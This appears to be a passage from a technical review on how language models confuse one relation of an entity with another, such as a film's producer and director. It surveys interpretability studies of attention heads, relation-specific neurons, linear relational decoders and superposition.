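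Internal states may also add little to what the output already reveals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a detector from the question, the answer, token probabilities and repeated samples. Adding internal states improved its AUROC by only about 0.004 when Llama 3.1 8B recalled cybersecurity identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first task left little room for improvement because the identifiers alone were often enough to detect the error, and neither task tested facts about well-known entities.

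Evidence from outside the model can help detect wrong answers, although perhaps least with relation confusion. In *Popular but Wrong*, combining the model's confidence with the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. But a film and its producer also appear together in documents, so this count would often make a confused answer look right.

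### Error types in current models

As of December 2026, no published error analysis of a frontier model appears to count how often wrong answers would correctly answer a different question about the same entity. Recent analyses sort errors in other ways.

Calderon and colleagues distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the test facts, so most of their failures were of recall. These would include relation confusion about stored facts, along with every other kind of wrong answer about them. Extended reasoning reduced recall failures considerably, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts to about 96 per cent for the most popular pages and 83 per cent for the least popular. Relation confusion that persists despite reasoning therefore cannot be common for popular subjects, at least on this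 test.

Other studies classify errors by subject matter or by the kind of answer required. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) groups the mistakes of 30 models by topic. Fewer than ten of the models answered more than half of the questions about the tennis player Maria Sharapova correctly, which shows that models can find some facts about a famous subject hard. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test, uses categories such as wrong numbers or dates and wrong legal or institutional references. An error analysis in *Beyond Questions* records whether a reference text contradicts a model's statement or simply does not confirm it. The study also tested its automatic judge on false facts, made by giving an entity another entity's object for the same relation, and the judge accepted only 2.2 per cent of them. The study did not report a test with objects from the same entity's other relations.

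Similar labels can also mean different things. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) uses "relation-error hallucination" for wrong relations between entities, such as a wrong quantity or order in time.

*FactNet* (2026) comes closest to counting these errors. It tested two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, on 2,000 facts and classed 28 per cent of the wrong answers as "date substitution", which it illustrates with a death date given as a birth date. Another 34 per cent confused related entities, often with similar names, and 24 per cent gave distorted values.

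The 28 per cent may include errors other than relation confusion. Dates and periods made up a quarter of the questions and, judging by GPT-4o's error rates in English, about 36 per cent of the errors. If the other languages and Qwen followed the same pattern, more than three quarters of wrong dates would have to be another of the subject's dates for the 28 per cent to be relation confusion alone. That seems high, so the category probably includes some dates that match none of the subject's other facts. *FactNet* also does not break down the error types by popularity.

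Researchers have reported relation confusion in a newer model that was answering with search results. In *CounterRefine*, Huang and Deng (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 4,326 short factual questions using web search, then look for more evidence and reconsider. The second step corrected 180 answers and made 8 correct answers wrong. Huang and Deng attribute most of those 8 errors to confusion between relations or events. When asked who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India, Claude first correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, then switched to Indira Gandhi, whose government was behind the appointment. This case shows that a capable model can confuse closely related roles, but it provides little evidence about interference between facts in the model's weights, because the misleading fact came from the retrieved text.

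## How does a model select the relation, and how can the selection fail?

A model that reads "Blade Runner" retrieves many facts about the film at once, so if the question is about the producer, later processing has to pick the producer over the director and the screenwriters. In small models, much of this selection seems to work by addition. Some components raise the scores of many facts about the subject, others raise the scores of many answers of the type the question requires, and the right answer usually scores highest because both raise its score. This works well when the competing answers are of different types, such as a country and a sport. It is less clear how the model chooses between two answers of the same type, such as two cities or two members of a film crew.

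### Adding up evidence

The additive account comes mainly from the 2023 study of Pythia 2.8B by Chughtai and colleagues. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and traced the answer's score back to its sources with a method called *direct logit attribution*. Because the residual stream is a running total, the score of a token $t$ is also a sum, apart from a final rescaling:

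$$\text{logit}(t) \approx \sum_{c} u_t \cdot o_c,$$

where $o_c$ is the vector that component $c$ added and $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to score token $t$. Each term is one component's direct contribution. The method misses indirect effects, such as a head that changes what a later head does.

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could calculate how much of a head's support for "Italy" came from "Colosseum" and how much from "country". They called a head a *subject head* if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much to the right answer's score as the relation's tokens did, a *relation head* if the relation's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the subject's, and a *mixed head* otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

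Subject heads extract facts about the subject largely regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still raised the score of "basketball". One head that specialises in basketball attended strongly to Jordan's name whatever the question about him was. Google DeepMind's study of athletes in the same model also identified one of the sport heads. Applying only that head's weights to the vector at an athlete's name gave the right sport out of three for 98 per cent of the athletes.

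Some subject heads extract several related facts together. When Chughtai and colleagues applied a head associated with countries to Michael Jordan's name, it produced "Chicago" as well as "USA". A head associated with professors' universities produced "Chicago" and "Illinois", although Jordan went to university in North Carolina.

Relation heads, by contrast, raise the scores of many answers that suit the relation, largely regardless of the subject. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the five most important relation heads with their outputs for a different athlete, and the model was on average no worse at naming the sport. The MLPs at the last token had a similar effect. When the prompt asked for the Eiffel Tower's country, their combined output raised the scores of Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia the most.

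Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation, but they can still favour a competing answer. On the prompt about the Colosseum's country, one mixed head added 1.21 to the logit of "Rome" and 1.07 to that of "Italy". Other components made up the difference, and the model ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third.

Across all the prompts, subject heads contributed 18 per cent of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent. The calculation left out several components with a negative effect. Relation heads and MLPs supplied more than half of the logit, although neither group particularly favoured the right answer over others of the same type.

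The model's predictions depended on both sources of evidence. On country prompts, its average loss was 0.51, equivalent to a typical probability of 60 per cent for the right answer. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution lowered that probability to about 17 per cent, and removing the relation heads' direct contribution lowered it to under 2 per cent.

### A worked example

Suppose that each candidate answer $o$ gets a score $s(o)$ from the subject and a score $r(o)$ from the relation. The margin between the right answer $a$ and a competing answer $c$ is then

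$$\text{margin} = \big[s(a) - s(c)\big] + \big[r(a) - r(c)\big].$$

The table uses invented scores for two questions: which country Michael Jordan is from and which city Marie Curie was born in. Curie was born in Warsaw and studied in Paris.

| Question | Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's country | USA | 2 | 3 | **5** |
| | basketball | 3 | 0 | 3 |
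| | France | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Curie's birthplace | Warsaw | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Paris | 3 | 3 | **6** |
| | London | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Jordan's name adds 1 point more to "basketball" than to "USA", but the relation adds 3 points more to "USA", so the right answer wins by 2. Curie's name also adds 1 point more to the wrong answer, Paris, than to the right one, Warsaw. The relation adds the same 3 points to both because both are cities, so the margin is −1 and the model answers Paris. Raising the score for every city from 3 to 10 would leave the margin at −1.

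The Curie case is an inference from the mechanism, not something Chughtai and colleagues observed. Their ten relations never give one subject two answers of the same type. For athletes, they cover the sport, league and country, and for landmarks, the city, country and continent.

Adding scores is an approximate way to require two conditions at once. Chughtai and colleagues compare it to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by giving it one point if it is even and one point if it is divisible by 3, then accepting it if the total exceeds 1.5. Here the two conditions amount to "connected with Curie" and "a city", and Paris meets both as well as Warsaw does. A model that worked only this way would say Paris whether the question was about where she was born or where she studied.

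Two prompts in the study come close to this situation. For "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of", Pythia ranked Manchester first and Cambridge, where Turing had studied, second. This might reflect competition between two facts about Turing, but Cambridge is also a good guess for any British academic. For Stephen Hawking, who studied at Oxford before moving to Cambridge, Pythia ranked Cambridge first and Oxford only fourth, behind Edinburgh and Manchester.

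We can learn little from these results about how often selection fails, because Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and it usually ranked first. They also found it hard to collect many facts about one subject, because models generally knew few of them well. A small model like Pythia may therefore be poorly suited to testing for the crowding that the interference hypothesis predicts for popular entities.

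### Separating answers of the same type

To get Curie's birthplace right, the model needs something that favours Warsaw specifically when the question is about birth. In the example above, an advantage of more than 1 point would be enough. The question might provide this advantage by changing how strongly a head attends to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found a subject head that attended more when the prompt called for a country or a city, but they saw only a handful of such cases, all involving countries. This change in attention would help the model choose a city over a sport, but it wouldn't help it choose between two cities.

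Larger models may combine the subject and the relation earlier. In Pythia 6.9B, one attention head extracted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the words that expressed the relation. Earlier heads had apparently copied information about the athlete to those words. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked this copying, the head promoted much the same sports for every athlete. A vector that already combines "Curie" with "born" could, in principle, support Warsaw without supporting Paris.

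More direct evidence comes from Llama-2 7B. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied prompts such as "Mozart's mother is", for which the father, Leopold, is a competing answer of the same type. They used the logit lens to compare the scores of "Maria" and "Leopold" at each layer. The two scores stayed close at Mozart's name, but at the word "mother" and at the last token, the gap grew sharply from around layer 20 of 32. The scores were averaged over correct answers only, so the right name was bound to be ahead by the end. But the results show that something in the later layers distinguishes a mother from a father, which a general boost to names could not do.

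Word order may also affect how the model selects the relation. In "Mozart's mother is", the model processes the name before the relation, whereas in "The mother of Mozart is", the vector at "Mozart" can already reflect the word "mother". PopQA's questions about films also put the relation first, as in "Who was the producer of *Blade Runner*?", so the model could do some of the selecting while it is still retrieving facts about the film.

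A transformer could also avoid adding up competing answers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a theoretical construction that first retrieves the answers for every relation, keeping each one in a separate block of the vector, and then filters them. Each relation has a binary number, and each attention layer removes the answers whose relation has the wrong digit in one position.

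Suppose a model built this way stores four facts about *Blade Runner*, numbered 00 for the director, 01 for the producer, 10 for a screenwriter and 11 for the composer. When the question is about the producer, one layer removes the screenwriter and the composer, and the next removes the director, which leaves the producer, Michael Deeley. With $R$ relations, the process takes about $\log_2 R$ layers, so 1,000 relations would need about ten.

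This filter doesn't depend on answer type, so it would separate Warsaw from Paris as easily as a country from a sport. It could still confuse relations if it used a wrong digit. However, the construction shows that a transformer could filter this way, not that trained models do. Chughtai and colleagues found competing answers near the top of Pythia's output, which suggests that Pythia's filtering is incomplete.

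A model may represent some relations more clearly than others. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* trained simple classifiers to identify the requested relation from a model's internal activations. Their accuracy depended on how specific the relation was, estimated from the range of its possible answers. Architecture may matter too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reported a greater role for attention in Qwen-type models. The types of attention head found in Pythia may therefore not have exact counterparts in those models.

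### When the relation takes effect

The additive account explains which components support which answers, but not when the requested relation begins to control the output. Agarwal used patching experiments to find this timing for eight kinds of prompt. Three were about facts (capitals, official languages and chemical symbols), and five were about word forms or opposites.

Agarwal copied the last token's vector between prompts at every second layer. In the table, onset is the first of two consecutive tested layers at which more than 40 per cent of copies transferred the relation or the specific answer.

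| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Answer onset | Crossover in the conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 24 |

The order stayed the same for cut-offs from 20 to 50 per cent, but the gap ranged from 4 to 20 layers depending on the model and the cut-off.

Agarwal tested whether the copied vector contains the relation or a finished answer by copying it from a prompt about Japan's language into one about France's capital. The prompts used different countries because, if both were about France, the output "French" could mean either. Here, "French" would mean that only the relation had moved, while "Japanese" would mean that the answer had. At the layer where this worked best in each model, 79 to 86 per cent of outputs fitted a moved relation and at most 11 per cent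 fitted a moved answer.

The conflict test used the same kind of prompt pair and tracked the output across layers. In the middle layers, the output was mostly "French", which combines the new relation with the original country. In the late layers, it was mostly "Japanese". The change came within two layers of where the specific answer had begun to transfer in the first experiment. The control and the conflict test are so similar that their agreement adds little independent support, but random vectors almost never produced either result.

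Agarwal also *steered* the models by adding a vector to the internal state instead of replacing it. Agarwal made each relation vector by averaging the differences between the states for prompts that asked different things about the same entity. Adding these vectors in the middle layers produced the intended change in 62 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 1 to 25 per cent for vectors meant to change the entity. In the late layers, relation vectors still worked in 41 to 76 per cent of cases. The choice of relation can therefore still be changed in the late layers, although by then the model has usually settled on an answer.

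This timing suggests two ways relation confusion could arise. The middle layers could represent the wrong relation, such as "director" when the question is about the producer, and the later layers would then correctly retrieve the director, Ridley Scott. Or the model could represent "producer" correctly, but its subject heads could still give Scott the higher score. Both failures would produce the same wrong answer. Agarwal's experiments show that changing the model's internal state can switch the relation, but not whether or how often either failure occurs without that intervention.

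They also don't resolve the Curie problem. Capitals and languages are different types of answer, so a vector that changes "Paris" to "French" may specify only that the answer should be a language. A stricter test would use relations with the same type of answer, such as place of birth and place of study.

### Tracing real errors

Some studies have looked inside models as they make mistakes that no experimenter induced. In 2024, Yu, Cao and colleagues examined what they called extraction errors, in which the model appears to retrieve the right answer but does not select it. They compared the right answer with the 100 tokens that the MLPs had made most prominent at the subject. Attention at the last token favoured the right answer over these alternatives when the model answered correctly, but largely failed to do so when it made an error. They also copied in states from runs in which the model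 preferred the right answer, and the results again suggested that the failure lies in the attention heads in the upper layers, just before the output.

In many of these errors, the model came close to choosing the right answer. Adding random noise to the subject's input vectors made it prefer the right answer in about 55 per cent of trials, compared with 14 per cent for errors in which the model had not retrieved that answer. The wrong answers also tended to be more similar to the subject than the right ones were, as measured by the model's input vectors. Both results would fit a case like Curie's, where the subject makes the wrong city more likely. But the researchers did not check whether the wrong answers were true of the subject under another relation, so these answers could equally be loose associations.

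Two-step questions show more clearly how one relation can displace another. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou gave Llama-2 7B 568 prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is" and compared the scores of three names for each. In this example, the names were Leopold (the right answer), Maria (Mozart's mother) and Constanze (Mozart's own spouse). The right answer scored highest in 52.3 per cent of cases, the answer to the first step alone (like Maria) in 42.4 per cent, and the answer to the second step alone (like Constanze) in 5.3 per cent. A fourth name could have scored higher than all three, so these figures are not error rates for the model's output.

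Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou traced the "Maria" errors to the word "mother". The model's vector at that word is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is". In the upper layers, this vector already supports "Maria". It reaches the last token only at around layer 28, which is too late for the model to look up Maria's other facts properly. As a result, "Maria" gains more than "Leopold".

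Activation patching gave similar results. The vector at "mother" accounted for 5.4 per cent of the measured effect in wrong cases and 1.7 per cent in correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B also relied more on this word when they were wrong.

Answering "Maria" here is relation confusion, but the prompt contains the word "mother". The errors show that a model can fail to move on from a relation it has just read. This is different from mixing up relations in a simple question about a famous person, where the prompt doesn't mention the wrong relation. The study also did not compare popular and obscure people.

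*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also traces the choice of relation, in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses *attribution graphs*, which map how a model's internal features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, influence each other and the output. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one route ran from Dallas to Texas, and another ran from "capital" to a group of features that promote naming a capital. Together they supported "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the capital-naming features, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, it named other states' capitals.

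They also traced a mistake that Claude made on its own. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Claude has features that lead it to decline questions by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

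This example suggests another reason why models might make mistakes about popular entities, although it is not relation confusion, since other people wrote the paper. A model may recognise a name and try to answer even though it has not learned the particular fact. Its other facts about the person could then shape the guess without having interfered with recall. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples may not be typical.

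Researchers can study errors more systematically by tracing what produced the difference in score between the wrong token and a correct alternative. For a question about the producer of *Blade Runner*, this could show whether "Ridley" scored higher than "Michael" because of the film's title or because the model made too little use of the word "producer". Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study small Qwen3 models' failures in mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. They could find a suitable pair of tokens for only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and the traces were informative in some cases but not others. None of the four benchmarks tested recall of facts about entities.

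## Do related relations share neurons and other internal parts?

Related relations share far more of a model's internal parts than expected by chance. Many of these shared parts seem to handle a broad property that several relations use, such as the country something belongs to. This could make relations easier to confuse, because a neuron that responds equally to questions about someone's mother and father cannot help keep the two answers apart. But so far, the amount of sharing has poorly predicted which relations disrupt each other, and the studies that measured it did not test whether shared parts produce competing answers.

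### Neurons that respond to a relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied 12 relations in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. They set aside 50 facts per relation for testing. They turned the rest into prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" and kept those the model answered correctly. They defined "neuron" broadly, as any single output of the three matrices in an MLP, which gives 835,584 in the smaller model.

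To find the neurons for one relation, the researchers mixed its prompts with four times as many prompts about other relations. For each neuron, they averaged its output over all the tokens in each prompt and ranked the prompts by that average. A neuron scored well if the relation's own prompts ranked near the top. To calculate the score, called *average precision*, they took each of the relation's prompts, found what share of the prompts ranked at least as high belonged to the relation, and averaged these shares. If a relation's only two prompts ranked first and third, the score would be (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. They treated the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons as specific to the relation, and most of these were in the middle layers.

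In the 7B model, the sets for mother and father had 2,053 neurons in common, and those for occupation and sport position had 297. Two random sets of this size would share only about

$$\frac{3{,}000^2}{835{,}584} \approx 11.$$

The concentration in the middle layers raises the overlap expected by chance, but not by enough to matter. Even if both sets came from the same quarter of the neurons, they would be expected to share only about 43.

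The 2,053 neurons shared by mother and father are harder to interpret, because the prompts for both relations were largely about the same celebrities. The averages included the tokens of the person's name, so some of these neurons may respond to certain famous people rather than to questions about parents. This cannot explain the 297 neurons shared by occupation and sport position, since no other pair of relations shared more than a few subjects.

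Relations also tended to share neurons when they had the same type of subject, like a company's CEO and its headquarters, or the same type of object, like a company's CEO and a person's father. Liu and colleagues used the same method to find neurons for concepts such as "company" and "landmark". In the 13B model, the company neurons overlapped with those for the CEO relation, and the landmark neurons overlapped with those for a landmark's continent. But most neurons belonged only to a relation or only to a concept.

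### Removing one relation's neurons

Liu and colleagues then set the output of a relation's 3,000 neurons to zero and asked the model the 50 held-out questions. Accuracy fell for most relations, but removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The held-out questions were about new subjects but used the same wording, so some neurons might respond only to particular phrases. This is unlikely to fully explain the drop in accuracy, because removing neurons found with English prompts usually lowered accuracy in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese too.

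Removing one relation's neurons affected other relations in both directions:

- **Lower accuracy.** Removing the father neurons made the model worse at naming mothers. In both models, removing the neurons for an athlete's sport strongly affected questions about the athlete's position, but not the other way round. Removing the neurons for a star's constellation also lowered accuracy on which continent a landmark is on.
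- **Higher accuracy.** In the 7B model, accuracy on mothers improved when the researchers removed the neurons of 5 of the 11 other relations, most of them not closely related. In both models, removing the CEO neurons slightly improved accuracy on company headquarters.

Liu and colleagues conclude that high overlap does not necessarily mean high interference. The CEO and headquarters relations shared many neurons in the 7B model, yet removing one relation's neurons slightly helped the other. Overlap also cannot explain why the effect between sport and position ran mainly one way, because the number of shared neurons is the same in both directions.

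Many of these effects could be small. With 50 questions per relation, one answer changes accuracy by two percentage points. The study reports each change as a share of the original accuracy, which makes it look larger. An increase from 20 correct answers to 22 would appear as 10 per cent rather than four percentage points. Each model also has 132 pairs of different relations, so a few improvements could easily occur by chance.

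The two models differed in which relations affected each other. For example, removing the neurons for a landmark's country improved accuracy on the landmark's continent in the 7B model but reduced it in the 13B model. Several location relations also shared many neurons in the 13B model but not in the 7B model. Which relations share neurons may therefore depend partly on a model's size or on chance differences in training.

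Liu and colleagues recorded only whether answers were right, so these results don't measure relation confusion. Removing the father neurons made the model worse at naming mothers, which suggests that both relations depend on many of these neurons. If the neurons mainly promoted the father's name as a competing answer, removing them should have made the model better at naming mothers. The improvements in other pairs could come from less competition between answers or from any other change that favoured the right one.

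Individual facts also seem to depend on many neurons at once. Across the 12 relations, the 7B model answered 103 questions correctly with the top 1,000 neurons removed but not with all 3,000 removed. When the researchers removed only the other 2,000, the model failed on 25 of these questions. The facts that the models still recalled with all 3,000 neurons removed generally appeared more often in a large public text collection, although the difference was statistically significant only for the 13B model (p = 0.03, against 0.11 for the 7B model). Damage to any one set of neurons may therefore affect common facts less, which is a reason to doubt that popularity makes recall more fragile.

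Relations can also share attention heads. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) disabled heads in Llama 3.1 8B that were chosen to stop the model from copying an irrelevant answer for one relation. This also reduced copying for other relations, especially related ones.

### Linear relation decoders

Another way to compare relations is to ask what calculation turns a subject into an answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a simple formula can stand in for much of the model's processing:

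$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r.$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix $W_r$ and the constant vector $b_r$ depend on the relation $r$ but not on the subject. For the relation "plays the instrument", the same $W_r$ and $b_r$ should turn the vector for Miles Davis into one that predicts "trumpet", and the vector for Carol Jantsch into one that predicts "tuba".

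To calculate $W_r$, Hernandez and colleagues took eight example subjects and measured how a tiny change in each number of $s$ would change each number of $o$. For each subject, these rates of change form a table called a *Jacobian*, and $W_r$ is the average of the eight tables. The constant $b_r$ is the average of $o$ minus the Jacobian times $s$. The formula tends to underestimate the effect of the subject, so they multiplied $W_r$ by a number $\beta$ greater than 1.

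Hernandez and colleagues tested these decoders on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. A decoder's *faithfulness* is how often its top token for a new subject matches the model's own. It was above 60 per cent for almost half of the relations. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6 per cent, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. They suggest that relations whose answers are names of people or companies may have too many possible answers for a linear code in one layer. If so, the method may work poorly for relations between a film and its crew.

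They also ran the decoders in reverse to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". Such edits often worked, and generally worked better for relations with more faithful decoders. The model therefore appears to use the information that the decoders read.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), Valer, Gresele and colleagues used a method that avoids the Jacobian. They found that how well a linear formula fits a relation varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear representations of a relation are strongly associated with how often its subjects and objects appear together in the training data.

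Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that much of the variation in how faithful relations' decoders are depends on what the model associates with the subject before it is asked a question. They gave OLMo 3 7B the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" and measured how highly a readout of the subject's vector ranked the answers to 28 relations. This ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relations' decoders, and at between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. In OLMo, the number of documents mentioning subject and object together predicted faithfulness (a correlation of 0.46), but the number mentioning a relation's subjects did not (0.14). These figures compare whole relations, so they do not show whether popular entities are easier or harder to decode within a relation.

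### Using one relation's decoder for another

If each relation had a separate calculation, a decoder for one should fail on the others. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying every decoder to the subjects of every other relation. They used the 47 original relations and then a set of 79 that included more related ones.

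Most decoders worked best on their own relation, but some worked on whole groups of relations. Three decoders extract the gender that GPT-J associates with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic, and each scored around 0.65 on all three relations. The occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the characteristic decoder did. Other groups formed around countries and antonyms, and similar groups appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX 20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract broad properties, such as "the country of this thing", rather than specific relations.

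Some of this transfer is less impressive than it looks. Because the only answers are "man" and "woman", always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5. Some decoders also worked for superficial reasons. The first-letter decoder could produce superlatives, probably because "big" and "biggest" start with the same letters. Most importantly, the gender decoders apply to different kinds of subject, whereas relation confusion involves two relations of the same subject.

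Rohweder and colleagues came closer to that situation by comparing a country's capital with its largest city. They used 22 countries where the two differ and OLMo 3 7B answered both questions correctly. They also compared the sport and playing position of 24 athletes. They split each decoder into the part that depends on the subject, $\beta W_r s$, and the constant, $b_r$, and combined one relation's constant with the other relation's subject part. The table shows how many answers were correct for the relation that supplied the constant.

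| Relation supplying the constant | Subject part from the same relation | Subject part from the other relation | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Playing position | 19 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Sport | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

The swap made little difference except for the largest city, and calculating the constants from other subjects shrank even that gap to about two countries on average. The constant therefore seems to specify the relation, while the subject part supplies information that both relations can use. However, the decoders reproduced only 12 of the model's 22 correct answers for each country relation, so the model must also do something the decoders don't capture.

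This result suggests which relations a shared calculation could keep apart. If two relations use the same matrix $W$, the score of a candidate answer $o$ is, up to a final rescaling,

$$\text{score}_r(o) = \beta\,u_o \cdot W s + u_o \cdot b_r,$$

where $u_o$ is the vector the model uses to score that answer. Only the second term changes with the relation, and it is the same for every subject. The constant for "capital" can favour Canberra over Sydney because Canberra is a capital whatever the question. A constant for "mother" could likewise favour women's names. But a constant for "birthplace" that favoured Warsaw over Paris for Marie Curie would do the same for someone born in Paris who studied in Warsaw. To answer correctly for both people, the model needs a subject part that differs between the relations, or some non-linear step.

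The mother and father relations would have been a stricter test, since the dataset has 748 people with both and the answers are all names. But the decoders for them matched the model only about 7 per cent of the time, so there was too little to swap.

While choosing countries for the test, Rohweder and colleagues also found that OLMo confused the two relations in its own answers. They excluded nine of 31 candidate countries because OLMo gave the same city as both the capital and the largest city. For eight of these, including Ecuador, Malta and the Philippines, it named the capital as the largest city, and for Burundi it named the largest city as the capital. In total, 9 of 62 answers (about 15 per cent) were wrong in this way, and each was the correct answer to the other question.

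These errors do not fit the idea that popularity causes confusion. OLMo distinguished the capital from the largest city for the United States, China, India and Brazil, but mixed them up for places such as Liechtenstein, San Marino and Micronesia. The errors also have other possible explanations. In most countries the capital is the largest city, so the capital is a sensible default answer when the model has not learned the largest city. Each prompt also began with eight solved examples from outside the test countries, and in most of these the largest city was probably the capital, which would encourage the same answer. For the Philippines, "Manila" can also mean the whole metropolitan area, which includes the larger Quezon City.

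### Which relations are easy to tell apart?

A model could use the same parts for several relations and still clearly represent which one a question is about. Popovič and Färber tested this in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They trained relation classifiers on the outputs of attention heads just before the model produced the object, using five examples of each of 16 relations.

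For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers' average F1 score was 72 per cent. This score combines how many examples of a relation a classifier finds with how often it is right when it chooses that relation. Scores for individual relations ranged from 40 per cent for "part of" to 99 per cent for "constellation". Classifiers were less precise for relations with many possible answers and for those whose signal was spread across many attention heads.

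The classifiers were also less precise when the same subject and object tended to be connected by several relations, as when one person both directed and produced a film. Popovič and Färber suggest that the model may represent such relations in overlapping directions, which would be a form of superposition, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that general relations like "part of" are hard to recognise from a sentence. A classifier's mistake also doesn't mean that the model mixes up the relations, since the model may still produce the right object.

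### Shared properties and separate attributes

A model can use the same parts for related relations and still store an entity's attributes separately. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a test of whether researchers can find a feature in a model's internal vectors that controls one attribute of an entity without affecting the others. For example, a successful intervention on Paris would change the model's answer about the city's country but not its answers about the city's continent or language. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used these three attributes of cities and found that they could generally be separated. Replacing the whole vector did not separate them, because it changed every attribute at once.

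However, these attributes have different types of answers, as in Agarwal's experiments. The *MIB* experiment covered only cities. *RAVEL* also includes the birth years and award years of Nobel laureates, which would be a stricter test because both answers are years.

In the small transformers trained for *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, relations shared one vector per subject, which contained all the subject's attributes. A different linear map for each relation could read out the right attribute. The MLP that selected the answer was not tied to particular facts. When the researchers replaced the facts with new random ones and rebuilt the subject vectors to match, the same MLP still selected many of the right answers without retraining.

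On current evidence, language models seem to use broad properties that serve several relations, together with a weaker signal for the particular relation. The evidence is strongest for relations whose answers come from a small set, such as countries or sports. It is much weaker for relations involving people, because linear decoders largely fail on mother and father, and the studies did not test film crew relations such as producer and director.

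## Why would facts stored in the same weights interfere?

If a model stores many facts in the same weights, looking up one can also partly retrieve others. This interference is strongest between facts that the model looks up in similar ways, such as the producer and the director of one film, which is a theoretical reason to expect relation confusion. But training can, in theory, remove much of the interference, and no published study appears to have measured how much remains between two facts about the same subject in a real language model.

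### Superposition

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but far more if they can overlap slightly. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. *Superposition* means using overlapping directions to store more features or facts than there are dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this interference in tiny networks that had to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. When most features were inactive most of the time, a network with two dimensions could store five features, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. Activating one feature produces a false signal of 0.31, the cosine of the angle between neighbours, at each of the two features next to it. The network can remove these false signals by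 ignoring weak signals, but this can fail when several features are active at once. If the two features on either side of an inactive one are active, the inactive feature gets a signal of 0.62. The two active features get only 0.19 each, because they point in nearly opposite directions and partly cancel out.

Full-sized language models have many more dimensions, but they also seem to rely on superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that in four families of open models, the squared overlap between representation vectors was inversely proportional to the model's width, as it would be if the vectors were spread almost evenly through the space.

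### Looking up a fact in a matrix

An *associative memory* is a weight matrix that returns a stored value vector when given the matching key vector. The simplest version adds up one product for each fact:

$$W = \sum_{j} v_j k_j^{\top},$$

where $k_j$ is the key for fact $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector for its answer. Multiplying this matrix by the key for fact $i$ gives

$$W k_i = (k_i \cdot k_i)\, v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j .$$

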